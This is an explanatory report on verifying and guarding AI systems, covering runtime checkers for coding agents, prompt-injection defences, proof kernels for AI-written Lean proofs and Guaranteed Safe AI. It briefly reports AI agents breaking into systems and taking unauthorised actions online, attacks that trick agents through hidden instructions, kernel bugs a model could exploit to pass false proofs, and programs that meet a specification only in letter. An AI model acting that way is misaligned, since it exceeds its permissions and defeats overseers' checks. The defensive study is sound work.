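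Looking for problems afterwards is less reliable than limiting what agents can run and reach. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents of similar severity, but the break-ins had already happened.

Some tests need the internet, so a checker can't ban all outside connections. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes the company's own incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online. A checker for such a test would need a list of permitted destinations, and perhaps of what the model may do at each.

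### When safe and harmful actions look alike

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) argues that writing more rules does not help with some actions. Yang tested 170 existing rules on 189 actions, such as commands, database queries and software installations. The rules gave the right verdict (allow, warn, block or send for review) on 48 percent of the actions. Yang then wrote more rules for cloud services and related systems, which raised the figure to 56 percent.

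The additional rules did not change accuracy in three of the eight categories: databases (29 percent), software packages (50 percent) and monitoring tools (59 percent). Three strong language models acting as judges scored about 84 to 85 percent overall, and the best of them scored between 78 and 86 percent in those three categories.

Yang concludes that the limit is "structural". In these categories, a harmful action can look the same as a harmless one, so a rule that blocks one also blocks the other.

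The evidence for this is limited. Yang is the study's only author and used a curated set of actions, although a second person labelled them independently and mostly agreed. The eight categories average about 24 actions each, so the new rules may not have addressed the cases that happened to be in the test. Two other categories that Yang also classifies as depending on intent did improve, from 52 to 65 percent for network traffic and from 36 to 48 percent for automated build systems.

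The rules also did better than the judges on 630 more familiar actions from an earlier benchmark, scoring 95.4 percent against the best judge's 91.0 percent.

Yang's most extreme example is a pair of identical commands that read a stored password, one run to fix a fault and the other to steal the password. Neither a rule nor a language model can distinguish them if it is given only the command. Any checker needs more information or has to guess which purpose is more likely. A simple program could look up many of the missing facts.

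| Safe action | Harmful look-alike | What separates them | Could a simple checker use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending usage statistics to the team's server | Sending passwords to a stranger's server | The destination and the source of the data | Yes, if it tracks both |
| Reading 100 database rows to answer a question | Copying the whole table to an outside server | The number of rows and the destination | Yes, if the database reports them |
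| Installing a well-known package | Installing an impostor with a similar name | Whether the exact package is on an approved list | Yes, if someone maintains the list |
| Reading a password to fix a fault | Reading it to steal it | What happens to the password next | Partly, by blocking later transfers |

In the last case, the checker can let the agent read the password and then restrict where the password goes, without working out why the agent is reading it. Richer context would therefore let rules handle many of Yang's cases, but not those where the harm lies in the meaning of a text.

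### Letting a model narrow the rules

A language model can still help with the remaining cases, and its mistakes do less damage if it can raise the severity of the rules' verdict but never lower it. When Yang tested this on the 630 familiar actions, accuracy rose from 95.4 to 98.3 percent, and the share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 6.1 to 0.9 percent, with no increase in false alarms.

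*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar limit into a system that creates a new policy for each task. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes rules for that task. The model does not read emails, web pages or anything else an attacker might have written. An ordinary program then checks each tool call against the rules.

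If the user asks the agent to "pay my Acme invoice", the rules require it to read the list of invoices first. It may then make one payment, which must go to Acme and match the amount of an Acme invoice on the list. The rules can refer to that amount before anyone knows what it is, because the checker fills it in when the agent reads the list.

A comparison of this kind cannot check every requirement. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarise a file of notes and email the summary to Alice. Fixed rules can require the agent to read that file and then send one email, only to Alice. To check that the email faithfully summarises the notes, the system gives a language model both texts and asks it a yes-or-no question.

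If F is the set of actions that the fixed rules permit and J is the set that the model approves, the agent may take only the actions in both:

permitted actions = F ∩ J

This set can never be larger than F. If hidden instructions in the notes trick the model into approving everything, the permitted actions are F, and the agent can still send only one email, to Alice, though that email might contain false statements.

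This guarantee depends on the fixed rules, which a language model also writes. If the model makes the rules too loose, the later check may not catch what they let through, particularly because the same model wrote the rules and acted as the agent in every test.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the rules by assuming that an attacker completely controlled the agent and that every yes-or-no check returned "yes". They then looked for any permitted sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. On a benchmark of short tasks, the rules prevented 93 to 95 percent of 949 attacks, compared with 83 to 87 percent for a simple list of permitted tools.

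In a second benchmark, which had longer tasks, most attacks misused tools that the task required. Sapien prevented 65 percent of these attacks, and the list of tools prevented 32 percent. Of the attacks that succeeded against Sapien, 84 percent depended on the meaning of some content, such as what the agent wrote in a file. The other 16 percent succeeded because the rules were looser than they needed to be.

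Agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it, but the longer tasks took 679 seconds on average instead of 548, mostly because writing the rules took time.

The method works best with narrow tools. A call to a payment tool includes the recipient and the amount, which a rule can compare with an invoice. A call to a tool that runs any Python program includes only the program's text, and it is much harder to work out what an arbitrary program will do. Tiffany and colleagues disabled that tool in their tests, but a coding agent can do little without running programs.

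### Tracking where data has been

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) handles arbitrary programs by running each command before deciding whether to keep the result. The command runs in a temporary layer over the computer's files, while the system records which files the command reads and writes. A separate program holds any outgoing network request until the checker decides. If the policy allows everything the command did, the changes become permanent and the request goes out. Otherwise, the system discards both.

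Each file has a label, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and labels follow the data. In simplified form, when a program combines several files into a new one:

label of the new file = the highest label among the files it came from

Suppose an agent may upload only Public files. It has a Public status report and a Sensitive inventory of the company's servers.

| Command | Report's label beforehand | Result |
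|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allowed |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allowed, and the report becomes Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Blocked |

The first and third commands are identical, but the checker can separate them because it has kept track of where the data came from.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and lists of exceptions, and a person reading it could easily overlook a gap. They therefore stated seven invariants, conditions that must hold after any sequence of permitted actions. One is that an agent starting without Secret data never receives any. Another is that the agent never gains administrator rights after reading sensitive or untrusted data.

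A language model drafts a proof that no permitted action can break an invariant, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms each step. The confirmed proof shows that the rules achieve the stated aims, but people still have to choose those aims and label the files correctly.

The proof is about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Tether translates the recorded behaviour of real programs into these actions, and the proof does not cover mistakes in that translation. The translation must therefore be trusted, as must the operating system, the recording software and the program that holds network requests. Sistla and colleagues looked for mistakes by generating random file operations and by having an AI agent try to break the policy. After they fixed the gaps, the agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero, but on only ten tasks.

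On two benchmarks of recorded coding work, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7 percent). The language-model monitor in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked 91.6 percent of the harmful runs and 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. When the monitor also received Tether's policy as text, it blocked only 3.5 percent of the harmless runs, but its catch rate for harmful runs fell to 89.2 percent.

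Tether's perfect score covers only runs in which it could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that used databases or background programs, which Tether can block but cannot yet trace in detail. They also found that 28 percent of the runs in one benchmark and 22 percent in the other required a judgment about content, such as whether a permitted change to a program was malicious. They had refined the policy using runs from the benchmarks, so the score does not show how well the policy would handle unfamiliar attacks.

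Of the 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files, which a developer might well want to know about. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the computer. Tether can record that the search opened a secret file but not whether the agent used the contents, so it treats them as used.

If one in 1,000 everyday runs were harmful, developers would get about 47 false alarms for each real attack and might start dismissing alarms, as clinicians did with drug warnings. Some of these false alarms are easy to prevent without improving the checker. For example, keeping secret files off the agent's computer prevents the alarms set off when a search happens to open one.

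## Accepting AI-written proofs and software

Checking proofs is one of the best tasks to give a narrow checker. The proof contains everything the checker has to examine, so it needs no sensors, and rejecting a bad proof harms nobody. In 2026, AI models wrote proofs far too long for any person to read, but people could still rely on them because a small program had checked every step. Engineers have begun to use the same method on ordinary software. In both fields, people still have to decide whether the statement the model proved is the one they care about.

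### How a kernel checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a precise logical language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes Lean as the most popular among mathematicians. Lean also checks Tether's policy for coding agents.

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel accepts it. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proofs. Other tools may search for a proof, and a language model may generate one, but the kernel needs a complete proof to check. A bug in a search tool can waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept a false theorem.

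A very small theorem shows how this works. It states that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

`theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

The symbol ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption. The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. The kernel determines what each part of the proof establishes.

| Part of the proof | What it establishes |
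|---|---|
| `h` | P and Q, by assumption |
| `h.right` | Q, the right half of the assumption |
| `h.left` | P, the left half |
| `⟨h.right, h.left⟩` | Q and P, by joining the two halves |

The last row matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the author had joined the halves in their original order, the result would have been "P and Q", and Lean would have rejected it. The kernel checks a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way, but with far more steps. The check is the same whether a person, a model or a random search found the proof.

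### What a reader must still trust

Someone who relies on a checked proof still has to trust four things:

- **The kernel.** It must not have a bug that lets a false proof through. The computer and the software that run the kernel have to work too.
- **The axioms.** These are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard ones, but an author can add others, or fill a gap with the placeholder "sorry". Lean can list everything a theorem relies on.
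- **The definitions.** Lean's natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. A reader who does not know this could misunderstand a theorem about subtraction.
- **The statement.** It must match the theorem that the author announced.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If an author writes this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

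Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but a working kernel will never accept a proof of it. People therefore discover the mistake when they can't prove the theorem. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. If the author had accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4, the statement would be true, and Fermat knew how to prove it.

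Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to deceive, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. A person puts the theorem statement in one file and the model supplies its proof in another, so the model cannot pass the check by changing the theorem. The person also lists the permitted axioms, according to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. The person can still state the theorem incorrectly.

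### Fermat in 11 days

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

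The agents made mistakes. On the last day, one agent reviewed a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) and approved it. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about. Even if nobody had noticed the error, the kernel would have rejected any proof of the lemma, so the mistake could have wasted the agents' time but not made the final theorem wrong.

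Human reviewers can take months to catch such mistakes. Anthropic recounts that Andrew Wiles presented his original proof in June 1993 and a reviewer found a serious gap only after two months of intensive checking. Wiles needed another year to repair it.

The agents' platform had checked each theorem separately, so the team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. They then checked it with comparator and with nanoda, an independently written kernel, and both accepted it. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof, but he succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and about 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, but checking one this large takes more memory than an ordinary computer has.

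### What people still had to judge

Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to state because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, though its proof uses advanced concepts such as modular forms. Readers can trust the result without checking how the agents defined a modular form, because the kernel has verified that the proof establishes the elementary statement. Anyone who wants to reuse the intermediate theorems does need to check their definitions and statements, since many are restricted versions of the famous results they are named after.

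The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetries. Scientific American puts the human proof at some 15,000 pages by more than 100 authors. By November 2026, the company Axiom Math had announced a computer-checked proof produced by its AI system. According to Xena, the file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of code from an AI-generated library.

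To understand the statement that Axiom's system proved, a reader must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the unusual "sporadic" groups. By mid-November, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. It regards the existence of the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is weaker evidence against that mistake.

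OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory also required expert judgment about physics. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts reviewed the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

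The formal theorem OpenAI first submitted was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction rests on. The kernel could not have detected this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the ideas.

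A formal proof sometimes covers less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems among them that have Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did. The code is valuable where it does cover the main result. Because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel catches, OpenAI has retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code.

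### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels have bugs too. Logicians call a bug "unsoundness" if it lets someone prove a false statement. A proof of one false statement is enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers say they had a fix ready an hour later (quoted by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

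The trick worked even with comparator, as Lean's release notes acknowledge (Lean, 2026). More surprisingly, a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the false proof. That kernel checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but had a different bug, which its developers had only just fixed. The proof contained an expression that got past both kernels.

The students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together by accident, but here one proof exploited two unrelated bugs. If A is the model that writes the proof and B is the kernel, the formula p_A × p_B assumes that A is no more likely to fail when B has a fault. A model that searches for faults in the kernel breaks this assumption, because a fault gives it a new way to produce a false proof. For the same reason, a kernel's long record with honest proofs is only weak evidence that it will reject proofs designed to exploit its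 faults.

AI also helps find these bugs before anyone exploits them. Earlier in July, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, though Lean's developers say it did not affect people who used comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove a contradiction, which Lean's developers fixed in September. Nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. Another overflowed a counter, which required at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

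The trusted base also includes software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts parts of a text, and the kernel's logic was not at fault.

These bugs all need carefully constructed input, so an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one by chance. A kernel that wrongly accepts a theorem also does no immediate damage, so mathematicians can run old proofs through a corrected version, although this can take some work. When Anthropic's team moved the Fermat proof to a newer version of Lean, 5,672 of its proof files needed individual repairs. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, plans to add simple commands for rechecking proofs with several kernels, to make this routine for every user.

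### Proving that software cannot crash

Programmers often look for crashes by "fuzzing", which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, which other programmers use to build software. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot try every input. There are about 10²⁴ possible inputs of just 10 bytes, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

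A proof can cover all possible inputs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude turned fuzz tests into proofs for 123 libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs, given any input under 64 megabytes, exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their own code).

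The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that a program with 18,000 processor instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 per instruction. Another proof assistant, Rocq, checked the proofs.

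Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes for them. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Trying to prove that a program never crashes is a good way to find such bugs, because the proof fails wherever a crash is possible.

The proofs are about the compiled instructions that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But they rely on a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. Most personal computers and phones use other processors, whose instructions would need their own proofs. The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use.

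A program can run without crashing and still give wrong answers, such as a calendar that puts every meeting on the wrong day. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such "logic bugs" rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. They break rules about how the software should behave, which developers often don't write down.

A proof can cover more when a detailed standard exists. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. Most programs have no such standard, so someone would have to write a specification first.

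### Meeting a specification only in letter

Suppose a company asks a model to write a sorting program and prove it correct. The specification is "The output must be in ascending order". The model writes a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list contains no items in the wrong order, so the proof is valid and the kernel accepts it.

The company could tighten the specification, but several plausible versions would still allow useless programs. Here is what each would permit for the input 3, 1, 3.

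| The output must be in ascending order and... | A permitted output |
|---|---|
| (nothing more) | An empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length, and use only items from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain the same items, each the same number of times | 1, 3, 3 |

Only the last version requires the program to sort. Sha's sorting example avoided the problem because its module kept the fast program from adding, deleting or altering items. Even the last version sets no time limit, so a program could meet it by trying every possible order, which for 20 items could take 77 years at a billion orders per second.

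The same thing can happen with real software. A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file must return the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged meets this specification but saves no space.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two bugs that its author found by fuzzing a version of zlib that had a proof of this kind. Neither bug contradicted the proof. One let an attacker overload the program through a part that had no specification. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that supports compiled Lean programs. The runtime was part of the trusted base, so the proof assumed that it worked.

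People can catch a careless specification by testing it on examples before anyone writes the program. For the input 3, 1, 3, a specification for sorting should accept 1, 3, 3 as the output and reject an empty list. Testing matters most when the same model writes both the program and the specification, because it may misunderstand the task the same way in both. A person can usually read the specification even when the proof is thousands of times longer.

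### Proving facts about a neural network

A model that writes proofs doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks its work. But if a neural network controls an aircraft, its outputs have to be safe, and a proof has to be about the network itself.

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues did this for small networks in *Reluplex*. The 45 networks were part of an experimental collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each took five numbers, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and chose one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Each had 300 internal units and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

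Each unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are "on", the network reduces to simple linear formulas that a program can check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided examining most of them by splitting a unit into its on and off cases only when it had to. It proved, for example, that networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs on which a network broke some other requirements.

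By 2024, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition was testing tools on networks including small vision transformers and VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. That is about 10,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks, but thousands of times fewer than the largest language models have.

Proofs about image networks, however, are usually much narrower. A typical task is to prove that changing one particular picture by less than a tiny fixed amount cannot alter how the network classifies it. Such a proof does not apply to the next picture the camera takes, whereas the aircraft proofs covered every combination of inputs within the stated ranges.

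Faster tools alone would not remove this limit. Engineers could state the aircraft rule exactly because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds, but they have no exact rule for what a car's perception system should report about every image.

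## Guarding general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model can write software, give medical advice and draft speeches, so its designers cannot list in advance everything a checker should forbid. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards depend on where people use the model. A user who asks the model to rewrite a paragraph may be improving their English or disguising plagiarism, and a guard that has only the request and the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

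### A world model, a specification and a verifier

One response is to describe the relevant part of the world so precisely that "harm" becomes an exact term. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts besides the AI itself:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
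- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and how probable an unacceptable one may be.
- The verifier accepts an output, or a whole AI system, only with a proof that it meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the risk that it does not.

Auto GCAS already works roughly this way. Its world model is a terrain map and the physics of a diving jet, its specification is a minimum clearance, and it checks one predicted recovery at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the approach to much wider domains. As with Simplex, nobody has to understand how the AI reaches its answers.

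They grade possible verifiers from 0 to 10. Ordinary testing is near the bottom, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 9, for example, if the world model is right, the true probability of failure is no higher than the figure the verifier reports.

### Balancing a power grid

Supporters of this approach often mention grid balancing as an application. A simplified, invented grid shows what the three parts would have to contain.

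An AI plans which power stations run in each five-minute period and tries to keep costs low. The grid's alternating current should have a frequency of 50 Hz. If a power station fails, demand exceeds supply, so the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls until batteries make up the loss. The specification is that the frequency must never fall below 49.5 Hz when any one station fails.

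The world model has to predict how far the frequency falls. While supply is short, the frequency drops at a rate of 50 × shortage/(2E), where E is the energy stored in the spinning generators. If the grid loses L gigawatts and the batteries add k gigawatts each second, the shortage shrinks steadily from L to zero in L/k seconds and averages L/2. The total fall is therefore:

D = 50 × L²/(4 × E × k)

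Suppose the largest station supplies 1.2 gigawatts, the generators store 150 gigawatt-seconds and the batteries add 0.3 gigawatts per second. The predicted frequency fall is 0.4 Hz, to 49.6 Hz, and the verifier accepts the plan. The AI then finds a cheaper plan that replaces some gas stations with solar farms, which have no heavy spinning parts. Stored energy drops to 100 gigawatt-seconds, the predicted fall grows to 0.6 Hz, and the verifier rejects the plan.

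This verifier needs only a few lines of code, but the world model it relies on must be right about every station and battery. If lightning disconnects two stations at once and the original grid loses 1.8 gigawatts, the frequency falls by 0.9 Hz. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which covered only single failures.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a way to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a plan that provably meets the specification will meet it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

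(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 105,120 five-minute periods. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a million per period, the guarantee holds for a full year with a probability of about 90 percent. Raising that to 99.9 percent would require an error rate of about one in 100 million per period, which nobody could confirm by watching one grid for a few years.

A real power grid has thousands of connected parts, and no single formula describes it. If a neural network controls the grid directly, a complete proof that it keeps the grid stable may be infeasible. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) suggests training a second network to produce a certificate of stability. The classic kind is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable. Such a function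 is hard to find but much easier to check.

The design also needs a monitor that compares the grid's behaviour with the model's predictions, and a backup controller that takes over when the two diverge. The backup is needed because something has to keep balancing the grid after the AI is switched off.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple founded, originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that passes only verified outputs. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA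 funding to develop safety-first AI*).

Late in 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand of the programme that would have developed specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

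It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that the riskiest models might not become openly available, which proved wrong. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely.

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and most of its work so far is theory and tools. ARIA lists 22 theory projects and is still building and testing an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write models and proofs. One of the early application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Eight newer projects, which share £22 million, will try to prove the security of real software and hardware, including code on millions of Android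 devices. Grid balancing is still listed as a possible later application.

Cybersecurity is urgent, and its world model is unusually easy to write because a program's world consists largely of a processor and a network, and people designed the rules for both. Success there would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the method works for a power grid, let alone a chatbot. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that it can substitute for work on AI safety.

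### Can anyone validate the world model?

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, the best-known critique, argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

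Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, a verifier might need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

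Supporters reply that Dickson sets too high a standard. Martínez Suñé, who now works on the ARIA programme, points out that the approach doesn't promise a failure rate of zero, since a specification can set an acceptable level of risk. The correction is fair, but a limit on risk also depends on the world model, as the grid example showed.

Another reader objects, correctly, that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. A checker could compare each order with a list, as Utah's prescribing systems compare a drug with their own lists. But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a broader system that would reject any sequence that could be used to make something harmful to health, and Dickson's objection applies to that system.

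Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that regulators and the public can challenge them. The second is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated plans to harm humanity would need an accurate understanding of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. The AI's understanding might also be in a form that no person could inspect.

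Bloomfield and Rushby criticize the approach for leaving out the steps where engineers most often go wrong. They divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that Guaranteed Safe AI covers only three: describing the environment, stating the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It doesn't explicitly include identifying the hazards or checking that the requirements deal with all of them. In the grid example, someone had to think of the double failure before any proof could cover it. The engineers of the 737 MAX failed to deal with the hazard of a single faulty vane.

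### Harms that resist specification

A specification for a chatbot might require that it never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this requirement is very hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful does not help much, because nobody can reliably determine what a model believes.

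Designers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of users who report being harmed. But a system that is good at meeting targets might lower that number by discouraging reports. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. More capable AI systems need more accurate specifications.

People are too complicated to predict, so under the proposal the world model can list everything they might do, and the output must be safe in every case. This works for a power grid, where the verifier can allow for any demand between 30 and 40 gigawatts. In conversation, though, someone might react dangerously to almost any message, so a verifier that allows for every reaction would reject nearly everything. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could write a specification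 that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, and that better AI will help people write and criticise specifications. They also recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system where its parts are too hard to specify. For example, engineers can define a collision between cars exactly without defining what a correct image classifier would output. But misleading a reader cannot be defined as exactly as a collision can. Dickson observes that even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context.

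### Guards that have guards of their own

Bloomfield and Rushby would let one learned model guard another, provided that a simpler system checks the guard. The chain continues until it reaches a conventional program that engineers can verify. They call a system "assuredly guarded" if this last guard uses no machine learning, even for perception, and "unassuredly guarded" if it does. The learned layers then need only modest reliability.

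For cars, they suggest giving the last layer several simple guards, each for one situation. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that looks further ahead and adjusts the speed. A simple detector would select the guard for the current situation.

Now consider an invented hospital assistant that answers patients' messages and books appointments.

| Guard | What it tests | Learned? |
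|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Whether the reply is sound medical advice | Yes |
| Small classifier | Whether the patient's message describes an emergency | Yes |
| Fixed rules | Whether the assistant is booking only for this patient, and only at free times | No |

For bookings, the final check is a verifiable program, so the assistant cannot cancel another patient's operation even if both learned guards fail. The program's fixed rules cannot test medical advice. If the assistant tells a patient that her chest pain is nothing to worry about and both learned guards miss the mistake, the rules will not catch it.

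The hospital could add a final guard that permits only replies from an approved list. A program can enforce that, but the assistant could no longer answer unusual questions. The hospital could also have a nurse approve every reply, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend to either ignore it or trust it completely.

Some harms that depend on meaning can still be tested simply. To check a lending model for racial bias, a program can submit an application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and compare the decisions. Schneider's monitors could not do this because they observe only one run. But the test misses discrimination through a substitute for race, such as postcode, and it works only where the software can repeat a decision at will.

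Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that general rules built into a general-purpose model cannot provide strong assurance. They recommend that model developers make it easy for companies building on their models to add their own guards, because those companies know what the model will be used for.

### Narrow classifiers as checkers

When no rule can recognise a harm, developers often train a classifier, a model that learns to sort text into categories. Each classifier covers one question, such as whether a conversation would help someone make a chemical weapon. AgentTrust found that language models assessed ambiguous actions much better than fixed rules did, which suggests why this approach is attractive.

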